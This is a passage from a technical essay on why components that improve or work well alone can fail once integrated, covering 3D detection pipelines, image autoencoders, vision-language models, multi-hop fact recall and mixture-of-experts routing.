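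They trained the baseline version of the disparity model to minimise errors in distance, and the new version to minimise errors in disparity, which was also the measure they used to compare the two. The average disparity error was 1.28 for the baseline and 1.21 for the new version. They then trained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

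| 3D detection | Baseline disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained on nearby pedestrians only | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained on nearby pedestrians only | 44.10 | 46.14 |

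Car detection probably got worse because of errors in the distance estimates it relied on. If the constant in the formula is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and one 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. Overestimating each disparity by 1 puts the near object at 9.8 metres and the far one at 44 metres. The disparity test counts these two errors equally. The new version was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

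This result depends on how the upstream model is scored, and an engineer who scored it by its errors in distance would probably have kept the baseline. The drops of about one point have no margin of error, so they are weaker evidence than the drop of almost seven points for pedestrians. Better disparity estimates do help if they are good enough, since Point-RCNN scored 68.06 on cars when it had the true disparities.

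The pedestrian results need a different explanation. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new version was more accurate, yet Point-RCNN got much worse. Frustum PointNet's 3D score barely changed, but its score for locating pedestrians in a top-down view fell from 50.49 to 48.29. Both detectors were trained on pedestrians at every distance. Wu and colleagues suggest that the distant ones had become noisier, which made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data, both detectors did better with the new version than with the baseline.

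This supports their explanation, because the new version's output evidently contained useful information that the detectors had failed to learn from. But the upgrade still did not help Point-RCNN, whose score of 34.20 is slightly below the original system's 34.42.

### Does tuning one part at a time still fail?

Image-generation systems are a clear recent example. Many have an autoencoder, which compresses pictures into short codes and turns codes back into pictures, and a generator, which produces new codes. Developers usually train the autoencoder to restore pictures accurately, then freeze it and train the generator on its codes. In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained new generators on the codes of 13 autoencoders. The more accurately an autoencoder restored individual pixels, the worse the generated pictures tended to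 be, with a correlation of about 0.8.

Xu and colleagues explain that accurate restoration favours codes that are far apart, which make pictures easy for the autoencoder to distinguish. But generators tend to produce codes between those of known pictures, and if the known codes are far apart, the ones in between may not correspond to any realistic picture. The 13 autoencoders also differed in other ways, so the correlation does not prove that accuracy itself caused the harm. A measure that compares whole collections of pictures instead of pixels showed almost no correlation. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) also attributes the problem to a poor fit between the components. Generators make errors of similar size in every direction, while the decoder (the half of the autoencoder that turns codes into pictures) tolerates errors in some directions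 much better than in others.

Language models are now often part of compound AI systems, which combine components such as models, search engines and other tools. According to *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), ordinary joint training does not work on these systems because error signals cannot pass back through many of the components. Developers therefore often tune the components one at a time.

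In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a component's output can be judged on its own. They produced two possible outputs from a component, ran the rest of the system on each, and recorded which gave the better final result. A language model that judged the two outputs directly picked the better one in about 50% of cases, no better than chance. A scoring model trained on such comparisons picked it in 78%.

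They used these learned scores to tune the components of five systems, and kept a change only if it improved the whole system on a small set of test cases. All five systems improved. Other automatic tuning methods sometimes made a system worse. TextGrad lowered a question-answering system's score from 33.8 to 24.9. DSPy raised the same system's score to 44.9 but lowered a product recommender's accuracy from 21.2% to 18.2%, though a drop that small could be due to chance.

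Errors also cancel each other within a single language model's output. In *From Outcomes to Components*, Ye and Hu (2026) had three recent models repair damaged databases by choosing which rows to change and how to change them. When the researchers kept the chosen rows but substituted the correct change, 17 of 108 repairs got worse. In all 17, the model had also selected undamaged rows.

Suppose ten entries should each be 100, but a fault has halved them to 50. A model selects those ten along with ten healthy entries, which are already at 100, and raises all twenty by 20%. The damaged entries rise to 60 and the healthy ones to 120, so the sum of the squared errors falls from 25,000 to 20,000. Doubling all twenty instead would correct the damaged entries but push the healthy ones to 200, raising the sum to 100,000. The 108 repairs came from only six faults, so Ye and Hu's rate of 16% may not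 hold for other databases.

Improvements can also overlap. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports tests of four new components for a coding agent, each added alone. Three helped, with gains that added up to 11.1 percentage points, while the fourth, a new system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), made the agent worse. All four together gained only 7.3 points. Several of the components made the agent check its finished work, so the agent wasted steps on repeated checks when they were combined.

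A stronger filter can let through fewer mistakes, but the ones it lets through can be more harmful. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) examined systems that search for passages and give them to a language model. Adding a reranker improved the search, but the irrelevant passages that still ranked highly were more likely to mislead the model. The final answers did not necessarily get worse overall, because the model also received more relevant passages.

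Repairing a system of learned models at the wrong point can make it worse. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) compares language models that solve mathematics problems in one go with pipelines of several stages, in which later stages may not receive the original problem. The pipelines were up to 40.5 percentage points less accurate. Rewriting one stage's instruction increased one model's loss from 4.5 points to 36.5. Giving the problem again to the stage after a faulty handover helped, but on one of the two test sets, giving it to the stage before the handover made all seven models less accurate than they were with no repair. Newer models still lost accuracy in such pipelines.

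Engineers may not choose when a component changes, because suppliers regularly replace the models they sell. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) found that one replacement lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 under looser marking. A person might not notice the difference, but it could affect a program that needs answers in an exact form.

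### Does joint training solve the problem?

Wu, Guo and colleagues warned that joint training, the seemingly natural remedy, is "not a panacea", since downstream tasks can require conflicting changes to a shared upstream model. Joint training may also be impractical when a different company owns one of the models, or when some models need updating every few hours and others rarely.

*GenFirst* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and joint training of the autoencoder and generator in an image-generation system. The comparison used FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Separate training gave an FID of 36.33, and simple joint training gave 294.90. The joint training rewarded the autoencoder for producing codes that the generator could easily predict. Identical codes are the easiest to predict, so the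 autoencoder gave nearly every picture the same code.

Zheng and colleagues prevented this collapse by adding a term to the training objective that kept some randomness in the codes. They also trained mainly for good generation at first and gave accurate restoration more weight later. The FID fell to 5.10. When they froze the resulting autoencoder and trained a generator on it from scratch, the FID was 5.67, so most of the gain came from better codes rather than from training the two components together.

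With a second type of generator, the improved joint training gave an FID of 92.38, much worse than the 7.90 from separate training. But a new generator trained on the resulting autoencoder reached 3.57, the best of all. Joint training had again produced good codes, even though the generator trained alongside them performed badly.

Other developers have seen the same collapse. *SpeeDiff* (2026) prevents it with extra feedback from the finished pixels. *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (2026) also adds a training signal, which improved its FID from 8.01 to 3.32. In *Prometheus Mind* (2026), the developers tried to train 11 add-on memory components for a language model together, and accuracy fell to about one in eleven, the level of guessing. Training each component alone on a simple task produced a working system, though the developers describe this as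 an observation from development, not a controlled test.

*Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that joint training worked better than separate training for three language models that form a memory system for chat assistants. One model extracts facts from past conversations, one summarises the user's preferences, and one retrieves memories and answers questions. With the shortest conversation histories, accuracy was 50% without training, 57% after training the models one at a time, and 64% after training them together. With medium-length histories, the figures were 46%, 61% and 70%. Much of the advantage came from working out how much each model had contributed to the result. Joint training that rewarded all three only for the final answer reached 60% with the shortest histories and 64% with medium-length ones.

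*A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) found almost no gain in accuracy from training two models jointly rather than separately. One model searched for documents and the other used them to answer questions. On a set of questions that require combining facts, separate training produced exactly correct answers 29.3% of the time, and two kinds of joint training 29.1% and 29.5%. Joint training took almost twice as long, but separate training needed labels showing which documents were relevant to each question. Those labels may explain why separate training did so well, because they gave the search model a target close to what the answering model needed.

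These systems all do a narrow range of work, so none of the studies measures how a change in one component affects general intelligence. The effect ranges from about one point in car detection to tens of points in some language-model pipelines. An improvement counts as self-defeating if even one downstream model gets worse, which becomes more likely as a system grows. If an upgrade has a 2% chance of harming each downstream model, independently of the others, it will harm at least one of 100 about 87% of the time. Even then, the system's average score may rise if the other models improve enough.

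## Abilities that fail once built into a larger network

A component that works well alone can contribute little to a larger network, even without being changed. Neurologists see this in patients when damage cuts the connection between two healthy brain regions. Among artificial systems, vision-language models provide the clearest examples, because researchers can test the image encoder separately from the language model. The encoder divides a picture into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each one. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens, which the model then processes together with the words of the question.

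### The encoder alone and the whole model

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested four image encoders on six tasks that depend on looking at a picture rather than knowing facts. In three of the tasks, one picture has a reference dot and a second has four dots labelled A to D. The right answer is the dot on the matching spot, such as the left leg of a different animal. To test an encoder alone, they compared its numerical output for the patch under the reference dot with its output for the patch under each option, and took the closest match as the answer. They then put the same problems as written questions to a vision-language model containing that encoder. The developers of these models had trained only the projector, so the encoder was identical in both tests.

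These are the results for DINOv2, an encoder that learned from pictures without captions:

| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Match points in two photos of one scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
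| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 25–33% |

On four of the six tasks, the whole model did about as badly with the real picture as with a blank one, or worse. It also chose each answer letter about as often with the real picture as with the blank one, which suggests that it favoured certain letters whatever the picture showed.

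DINOv2 was the best of the four encoders on five of the six tasks when tested alone, but it did not produce the best vision-language model on any of them. A developer could not have picked the best encoder for the full model from the encoders' own scores, although where the full models all scored near chance, the differences between them may be mostly noise. Separate training does not fully explain the losses, because Fu and colleagues found similar drops in three widely used models whose developers had trained the encoder to work with the rest of the model.

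They considered three explanations. The visual information might be lost as it passes through the projector and the language model, the model might respond badly to the wording of the question, or the language model might receive the information and not use it.

To test whether visual information disappeared inside the model, the researchers repeated the patch comparison at successive layers of the projector and the language model. Accuracy mostly held up, though it sometimes dropped in the final layer. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) had reported a similar result for simple questions about a pair of circles and a line chart. Its linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, found the necessary information both before and after the projector.

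To test how much the question's wording mattered, Fu and colleagues placed up to ten trainable vectors before the question and tuned them on 1,000 examples. This helped only slightly, and using more than a few vectors brought no further gain.

They then trained the encoder, the projector and the language model one at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of values in each. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. In the dot-matching tasks, it also increased the early layers' attention to the marked points. They concluded that the language model was the bottleneck. The training test and the layer-by-layer test together support this conclusion well, but the training test alone is weak evidence, because the language model comes last and training it might compensate for faults in the encoder or projector.

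### How much of the gap is real

The dot-matching comparison favours the encoder because the researchers' calculation starts from the known positions of the five dots, while the whole model has to find the dots and connect each one with its letter.

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) removed this advantage by training probes only on the activity at the position where the model produces its answer. In one task, the model had to match an irregular squiggle with an identical copy in a second picture. Qwen3-VL-8B, a mid-sized open model, was right 41% of the time. Comparing the marked regions directly gave 100% accuracy, while the probe at the answer position reached 64%. The fairer test therefore reduced the gap from 59 points to 23.

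The failure is clearer in a version with familiar shapes. The model could usually name the reference shape, and it could always find the letter for a named shape. Doing one step after the other would have given the right answer about 82% of the time, but the model scored 63%.

Zhaoning Zhang also tested whether the model used the information that the probe had found. Erasing the relevant pattern of activity, or making it up to four times stronger, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Evidently, a probe can find a correct answer inside a network even when that answer has little or no effect on the network's output. All studies of this kind call for caution, because a successful probe shows that information is present but not that the rest of the network could easily have used it.

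The models failed at an earlier point when matching parts of different objects in real photographs. The activity for the picture patches contained useful information about the match, but little of it reached the position where the model produced its answer. In these models, the encoder processes each picture separately, so only the language model can compare them. Zhaoning Zhang traced the comparison to between 16 and 32 attention heads, depending on the model. Disrupting them lowered accuracy by 15 to 32 points on tasks with identical shapes or two photos of one scene, while disrupting other heads lowered it by at most 7.

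Training only these heads, which contain 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on the photographs by 25 to 28 points. This comes close to measuring integration sensitivity, since the encoder and almost all of the language model stayed the same. However, the result covers only one narrow ability, and the heads are themselves part of the language model.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training. It uses the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the relevant part of a picture, then masks the picture to highlight that part. This raised accuracy in four families of models, so their attention had already picked out useful evidence that their answers did not fully reflect.

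### When changing the picture does not change the answer

A vision-language model can also answer correctly without using the picture, because the question alone makes one answer likely. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested this by editing classic visual illusions so that the right answer changed. Many models kept their old answer. They may have memorised the standard answers to famous illusions, but the paper also lists low image resolution as a possible cause, so the failure may not always come from how the model combines vision and language.

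Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured the effect question by question in six models. For a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", software picks out the main noun, finds the spoon in the picture and blurs it. The model then processes the question twice, once with the original picture and once with the blurred one. The visual sensitivity index measures how much its predictions for the next token differ:

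VSI = Σ p(t) × ln( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability of token t with the original picture, q(t) is its probability with the blurred one, and the sum runs over all tokens. If blurring doesn't change the probabilities, the index is zero. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%. If blurring the spoon changes these to 80% and 20%, the index is about 0.04. If it changes them to 50% each, the index is about 0.37.

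Genpei Zhang called a question insensitive if its index was below 0.05. Between 40% and 97% of questions were insensitive, depending on the model and the set of questions. The models still used the pictures to some extent. In a sample of 200 questions for Qwen3-VL-8B, 42% were insensitive to blurring the relevant region, but only 6% were insensitive to blurring the whole picture.

If a model's answer stays the same when a picture is blurred, this could mean that its encoder did not represent the blur, or that the encoder represented it but the output did not change. To find out which, Genpei Zhang tested all six models on the same 83 questions, selected because Qwen3-VL's output had barely changed on them. Linear probes on each model's own encoder distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' most likely answer changed on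 only 2% to 11% of the same questions.

These figures look more dramatic than they would for questions in general, because the questions were chosen as ones on which Qwen3-VL rarely changed its answers. The low rates of change in the other five models are more informative, though different models tend to be insensitive on the same questions. On a comparison set of sensitive questions, the probes did better, at 86% to 91%, and the models changed their answers much more often.

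An unchanged answer may also be correct, since a blurred spoon may still be recognisable as a spoon. Noticing that a picture is blurred is a different ability from answering a question about it. On questions about whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth and none of the most sensitive fifth. On questions about basic visual features the pattern reversed, and it was wrong on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive.

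Genpei Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. That figure overstates the gap, because a probe performing at chance would score 0.5 and still leave a gap of about 0.4 or more. A sounder conclusion is that the encoders registered a change that rarely affected the answer on these questions. The experiment does not show where in the language model the information was lost.

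### Recognising something too late to recall facts about it

A language model that can recall a fact about something from its name may be unable to recall it from a picture. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) showed 14 vision-language models pictures of things with Wikipedia articles, such as the Perito Moreno Glacier, and asked factual questions, such as which country it is in. To exclude failures of recognition, they first had each model name what the picture showed and discarded the question if the name was wrong. Each model answered 1,000 valid questions.

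They put the same questions, with the name written out, to the language model from which each system's developers had started. Some of the 14 were native multimodal models, which learn from text and pictures together from the start and have no separate language model, so there the comparison was between text and pictures in one model. The researchers then repeated the test, asking the models to reason step by step before answering. These are the results for nine of the 14:

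| Model | Name in text | Picture | Name in text, step by step | Picture, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
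| Gemma-3-12B (native) | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o (native) | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Without step-by-step reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse with pictures than their language models did with text. Drops of two or three points on 1,000 questions could be chance, but the LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points.

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the loss to the order in which the layers process information. When the question contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is present from the first layer, and neurons in the early layers add associated facts, such as the country. Later layers move the relevant fact to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

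A picture of a glacier enters a LLaVA model as numbers that don't resemble those for any word. The layers gradually convert these numbers, and the glacier becomes recognisable only in the middle or late layers. By then the signal has passed the early layers that hold facts about the glacier, and it can't return to them because information passes through the layers only once for each token the model produces.

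Three experiments test this account. In one, the researchers added noise to the name or the picture and estimated how much each layer contributed to the resulting change in the answer. In the language models, the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the end of the question mattered. In the three LLaVA models they examined, only the later layers mattered. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or nothing, used both.

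In another experiment, the researchers trained linear probes at every layer to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well from the earliest layers.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to repair the failure. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that it had got wrong and its original language model had got right. They recorded the activity in the language model's early layers as it processed the name, and copied that activity into the early layers of the vision-language model. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same activity to a random position.

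This is good evidence that the early layers' contribution was missing, but weaker evidence that late recognition was the reason. The researchers had searched for the position where copying would most favour the language model's answer, which gave those copies an advantage over the random ones. They also tried back-patching, which copies a model's own later activity into its earlier layers so that what was recognised late can pass through them. This should have worked well if lateness were the only problem, but it recovered just 13%. The later activity may have been in a form that the early layers could not use.

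Forgetting could also explain part of the loss. Training on pictures changed the language model inside LLaVA, so it may have lost some of the original model's knowledge. Some training methods avoid this by freezing the language model.

Step-by-step reasoning can get around late recognition. If a model first writes "This is the Perito Moreno Glacier", the name then passes through all the layers as text. This reduced the gap between Pixtral-Large's scores with text and with pictures from 12 points to one, with no change to any component. LLaVA-1.5-13B closed half its gap, while LLaVA-1.5-7B gained nothing. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points with pictures although it had almost no gap to close, so writing out the reasoning must also help in other ways.

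Abilities can also fail to transfer in the opposite direction, from pictures to text. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave models computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each it would draw. Qwen2.5 and Pixtral models counted the shapes much better when they saw the finished picture. Given only the code, they did no better than the corresponding language models that had never trained on pictures. The counts improved after a model was further trained to produce, from the code, the internal activity that the picture would have caused. The models could therefore learn to use visual information for text, but they had not learned to do so from ordinary training on questions about pictures.

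### Facts known separately but not combined

The idea of late recognition came from research on text-only language models. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this, a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. The researchers collected cases in which a model knew both facts separately but could not answer the combined question.

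The researchers copied the model's internal activity into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe it, and noted the layer at which each name first appeared. When Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the intermediate name first appeared at layer 8 on average and the final answer at layer 17. In four of the six models tested, the intermediate name appeared later on average when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This suggested that the model sometimes identified Lennon only after the layers that could have supplied his wife's name.

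Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position in the sentence. But Biran and colleagues counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some successes may have been luck. Nobody could know in advance which pair to use, and the researchers expected step-by-step reasoning to be far more effective in practice.

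Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that models find the names in order. They tested two older models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on chains of up to four facts. When Llama 3 answered four-fact questions correctly, the final answer first became readable at around layer 4 on average, and the first intermediate name between layers 5 and 6. If the model had to finish each step before starting the next, the intermediate name should have become readable first.

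Liu and colleagues propose instead that the early layers retrieve many loosely related facts at once, including some needed only in later steps, and that attention in the deeper layers selects the answer. A model would then fail because the combined question does not activate the right facts strongly enough, or because the deeper layers do not select them. They found no reversal in two-fact questions, so their results do not directly contradict the earlier ones. The two accounts differ most for longer chains of facts.

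Testing a model on separate facts can overstate its ability to answer questions that combine them. Even when Llama 3 knew every fact involved, it failed 41% of questions that combined two facts and 59% of those that combined three or four. GPT-J failed 56% with two facts, 73% with three and 81% with four. Both models had to answer without writing out the steps.

### Models that lose little or nothing

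A larger network can also make up for a component's weaknesses. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studied three models built on CLIP, a widely used image encoder with known weaknesses. The researchers restricted the attention that normally lets each image patch's representation take in information from the rest of the picture. The language model could largely compensate for the loss, so the whole system performed better than a test of the weakened component would have suggested.

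A language model may not need training on pictures to make some use of them. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports connecting a 400-million-parameter encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. The researchers trained only a 50-million-parameter projector, and the system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures. A large language model's existing knowledge and reasoning help it answer such questions, so the test may not reveal the failures that Fu and colleagues found on purely visual tasks.

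Connector training can also determine whether a stronger encoder helps. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a stronger encoder raised general scores by 1.2 points when a separate stage of connector training came first, and lowered them by 2.5 points without that stage.

Thorough training on pictures seems to prevent most of the loss of factual recall. In tests by Venhoff and colleagues, both Gemma models answered equally well from pictures and text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored four points higher from pictures than its original language model did from text. They credit Qwen's results to its training on more than four trillion tokens of text and pictures, although these models differ from LLaVA in many other ways. Such training does not repair every connection, since Qwen3-VL, a later model in the same family, still failed to match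 identical squiggles.

### Visual errors in the strongest models

Most of these experiments used open models that are small by the standards of late 2026, because researchers need access to a model's internal activity. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when they had to answer every version of a question correctly on repeated attempts.

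Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More time to reason helped the models far less on these questions than on those using text and symbols. The strongest models evidently still have trouble with pictures, though mostly in a small share of cases.

The exam scores only a finished model's answers, so it does not by itself show that the fault lies in the connection between components. In the mug question, the encoder may have failed to register the faint steam, or the language model may have received that information but not used it. The small benefit of reasoning fits a weak encoder, because reasoning cannot restore a detail that the encoder missed. It also fits a weak connection, if the model reasons at length from an initial misreading of the picture. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the encoder alone on the same pictures, but outsiders cannot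 do this with closed models.

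## Experiments that keep the parts and change how they are joined

When a vision-language model writes out the name of a glacier and then recalls a fact about it, its components stay the same and only the path between them changes. Researchers have also made such changes deliberately, to see how much they matter. In a few experiments, they leave the trained network unchanged and vary only how they use it, which comes closest to the ideal test of integration sensitivity. More often, they start from the same design and data and change how training links the components, which also changes what the components learn.

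### Routing inputs to experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, the neurons that transform tokens form separate groups, called experts. A small network called a router scores every expert for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the outputs of those experts, weighted by their scores. Running only a few experts saves computation. Command A+, the model examined in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), uses only 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters for any one token.

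Because the router and the experts learn at the same time, an expert that happens to do slightly better at the start can receive more tokens, learn more from them and so receive still more. Eventually a few experts process nearly all the tokens, a failure engineers call collapse. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, linked collapse to overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples so closely that it handles new ones badly.

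Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use:

penalty = n × Σ f(i) × P(i)

Here n is the number of experts, f(i) is the share of tokens that go to expert i, P(i) is the average probability the router gives it, and the sum runs over all experts. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one of them. If the router uses them equally, the penalty is 1. If it sends everything to one expert with full confidence, the penalty is 4. Equal use doesn't ensure that each expert has a distinct job, though, since a router that chose at random would also score 1.

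Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured how much a network loses because its router has to learn. They invented tasks that follow a known set of rules. Each example contained some numbers and a label for the rule, so the numbers 1 and 2 might call for the answer 3 under an addition rule and 2 under a multiplication rule. They compared four designs:

- a single undivided network
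- a network with one module per rule, which learned its routing from the whole input
- the same modules with a router that received only the rule label
- the same modules with perfect routing, which the researchers set by hand so that each rule always went to its own module

Researchers trained about 20,000 small networks of various sizes and types on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. Modules with perfect routing usually did best, especially when there were many rules. Modules with learned routing beat the undivided network only slightly, and the undivided network sometimes did better when there were few rules.

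Collapse explains part of the loss. One of the researchers' measures of collapse is 1 − R × m, where R is the number of modules and m is the share of the work done by the least used one. It is 0 when all modules are used equally and 1 when any module is never active. Collapse got worse as the number of rules grew, even when the router received only the label it needed.

This result weakens the argument that training will find a good way of joining components on its own. Given enough capacity, the undivided network and the networks with learned routing could have computed anything the perfectly routed network did, and they trained on an endless supply of fresh examples. Training still didn't find the better arrangement. But the tasks favoured modules, because the researchers had built the tasks from separate rules and supplied exactly one module for each rule. They also didn't tune the training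 settings for each design, so learned routing might have done better if they had.

Separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions either. Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), trained small networks made of two densely wired halves that had to communicate to solve a task. The halves specialised only when the connections between them were extremely sparse, and even a moderate number mixed their functions. A system whose wiring looks nearly decomposable in Simon's sense may therefore not behave that way.

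### Giving experts a role

Designers can assign distinct roles to experts that don't develop them on their own. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) copied every layer of a small language model four times and gave each copy a role based on a brain network. The language expert corresponds to the language network, the logic expert to the multiple-demand network, and the social expert to the social reasoning network. The world knowledge expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people remember, daydream or follow a long story.

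Training had three stages. First, the researchers had another language model label each sentence in 3,055 worked solutions with one of the four roles, and trained each expert on the sentences labelled with its role. Next, they froze the experts and trained only the router. Finally, they trained everything together on 939,000 ordinary examples. The experts largely kept their roles through this last stage, although nothing in it enforced them.

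The most useful comparison is with a model that had the same four copies per layer and the same total amount of training data, but no assigned roles. The model with roles did as well or better on four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The gain was clear for a base model with one billion parameters, but for one with three billion, the differences were statistically significant on only some of the tests.

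Roles had a larger effect when an expert was removed. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report higher scores after removing the least relevant expert, but for two of the four question sets they chose whichever removal gave the best score on each group of questions, which inflates the gain.

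*EMO*, by Wang, Bhagia and Min, creates roles without labels. In an ordinary mixture of experts, each token can go to any expert. In EMO, the router averages its scores over a whole document, keeps a pool of the highest-scoring experts, and sends every token in the document to experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts that work on the same subject end up grouped together. The pool size varies randomly during training so that the model learns to work with pools of any size.

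The researchers trained an EMO model and a standard one with the same architecture, 128 experts and a trillion tokens of the same text. They then tested both on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many academic subjects, keeping only the experts most relevant to each subject:

| Experts kept | Standard routing | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| 64 | 39.4% | 42.5% |
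| 32 | 30.8% | 41.4% |
| 16 | 24.6% | 39.9% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 36.1% |

With all their experts, the two models score almost the same, and EMO trails by two points or less on the full models' other tests. With a quarter of the experts, EMO loses 1.4 points, while the standard model loses most of its advantage over guessing, which would score about 25%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the experts had learned. Those in the standard model specialised in surface features such as prepositions and punctuation, which occur in texts on every subject, so every subject needed most of the experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* likewise reports that most of the apparent modularity of Command A+ disappeared in a test of what its experts do. The way experts are joined can thus determine how well a model works when some of them are removed, while making almost no difference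 to its ability when complete.

### A shared workspace

A router sends work to modules, but the modules may also need to exchange results. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed as an account of consciousness, describes one way they could. In this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and compete for access to a small workspace, and whatever enters it becomes available to all of them. If the household robot that Thórisson and Nivel imagined had such a workspace, its vision module could report there that the cat was in the washing machine, and the laundry module would receive the report without a dedicated link between the two.

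A workspace needs far fewer connections than direct exchange, because each module needs one link to the workspace instead of one to every other module. But every module has to use a common format, and when several have urgent information to send, some must wait.

In 2021, Anirudh Goyal, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built a shared workspace for neural networks. Specialist modules competed to write to a few memory slots, which all the modules could then read. The researchers argued that the limited space encourages modules to specialise and keeps them coordinated. On several small tasks, such as answering questions about the relations between simple shapes, networks with the workspace did better than networks whose modules exchanged information in pairs.

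Later proposals are more ambitious but have less evidence. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, describes a system in which separate encoders for speech, pictures and text feed a shared workspace. A controller decides which encoders to activate, and later stages send predictions back to earlier ones. Luthra argues that a failure in one encoder would not destabilise the whole system and that engineers could add new encoders without retraining the rest. The studies of vision-language models give reason to doubt the second claim, because in those studies even a good encoder often contributed little until the language model had learned to use it. Luthra's experiment found that grouping a language model's internal features by subject made them more stable, but it did not compare systems with and without a workspace.

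### Blocking training signals in robot models

Components also influence each other during training, and this can be harmful. Joint training adjusts each component using gradients, which are signals that pass backwards through the network from the final output. If one component is new and the others are already well trained, the new one's early errors can disrupt what the others have learned.

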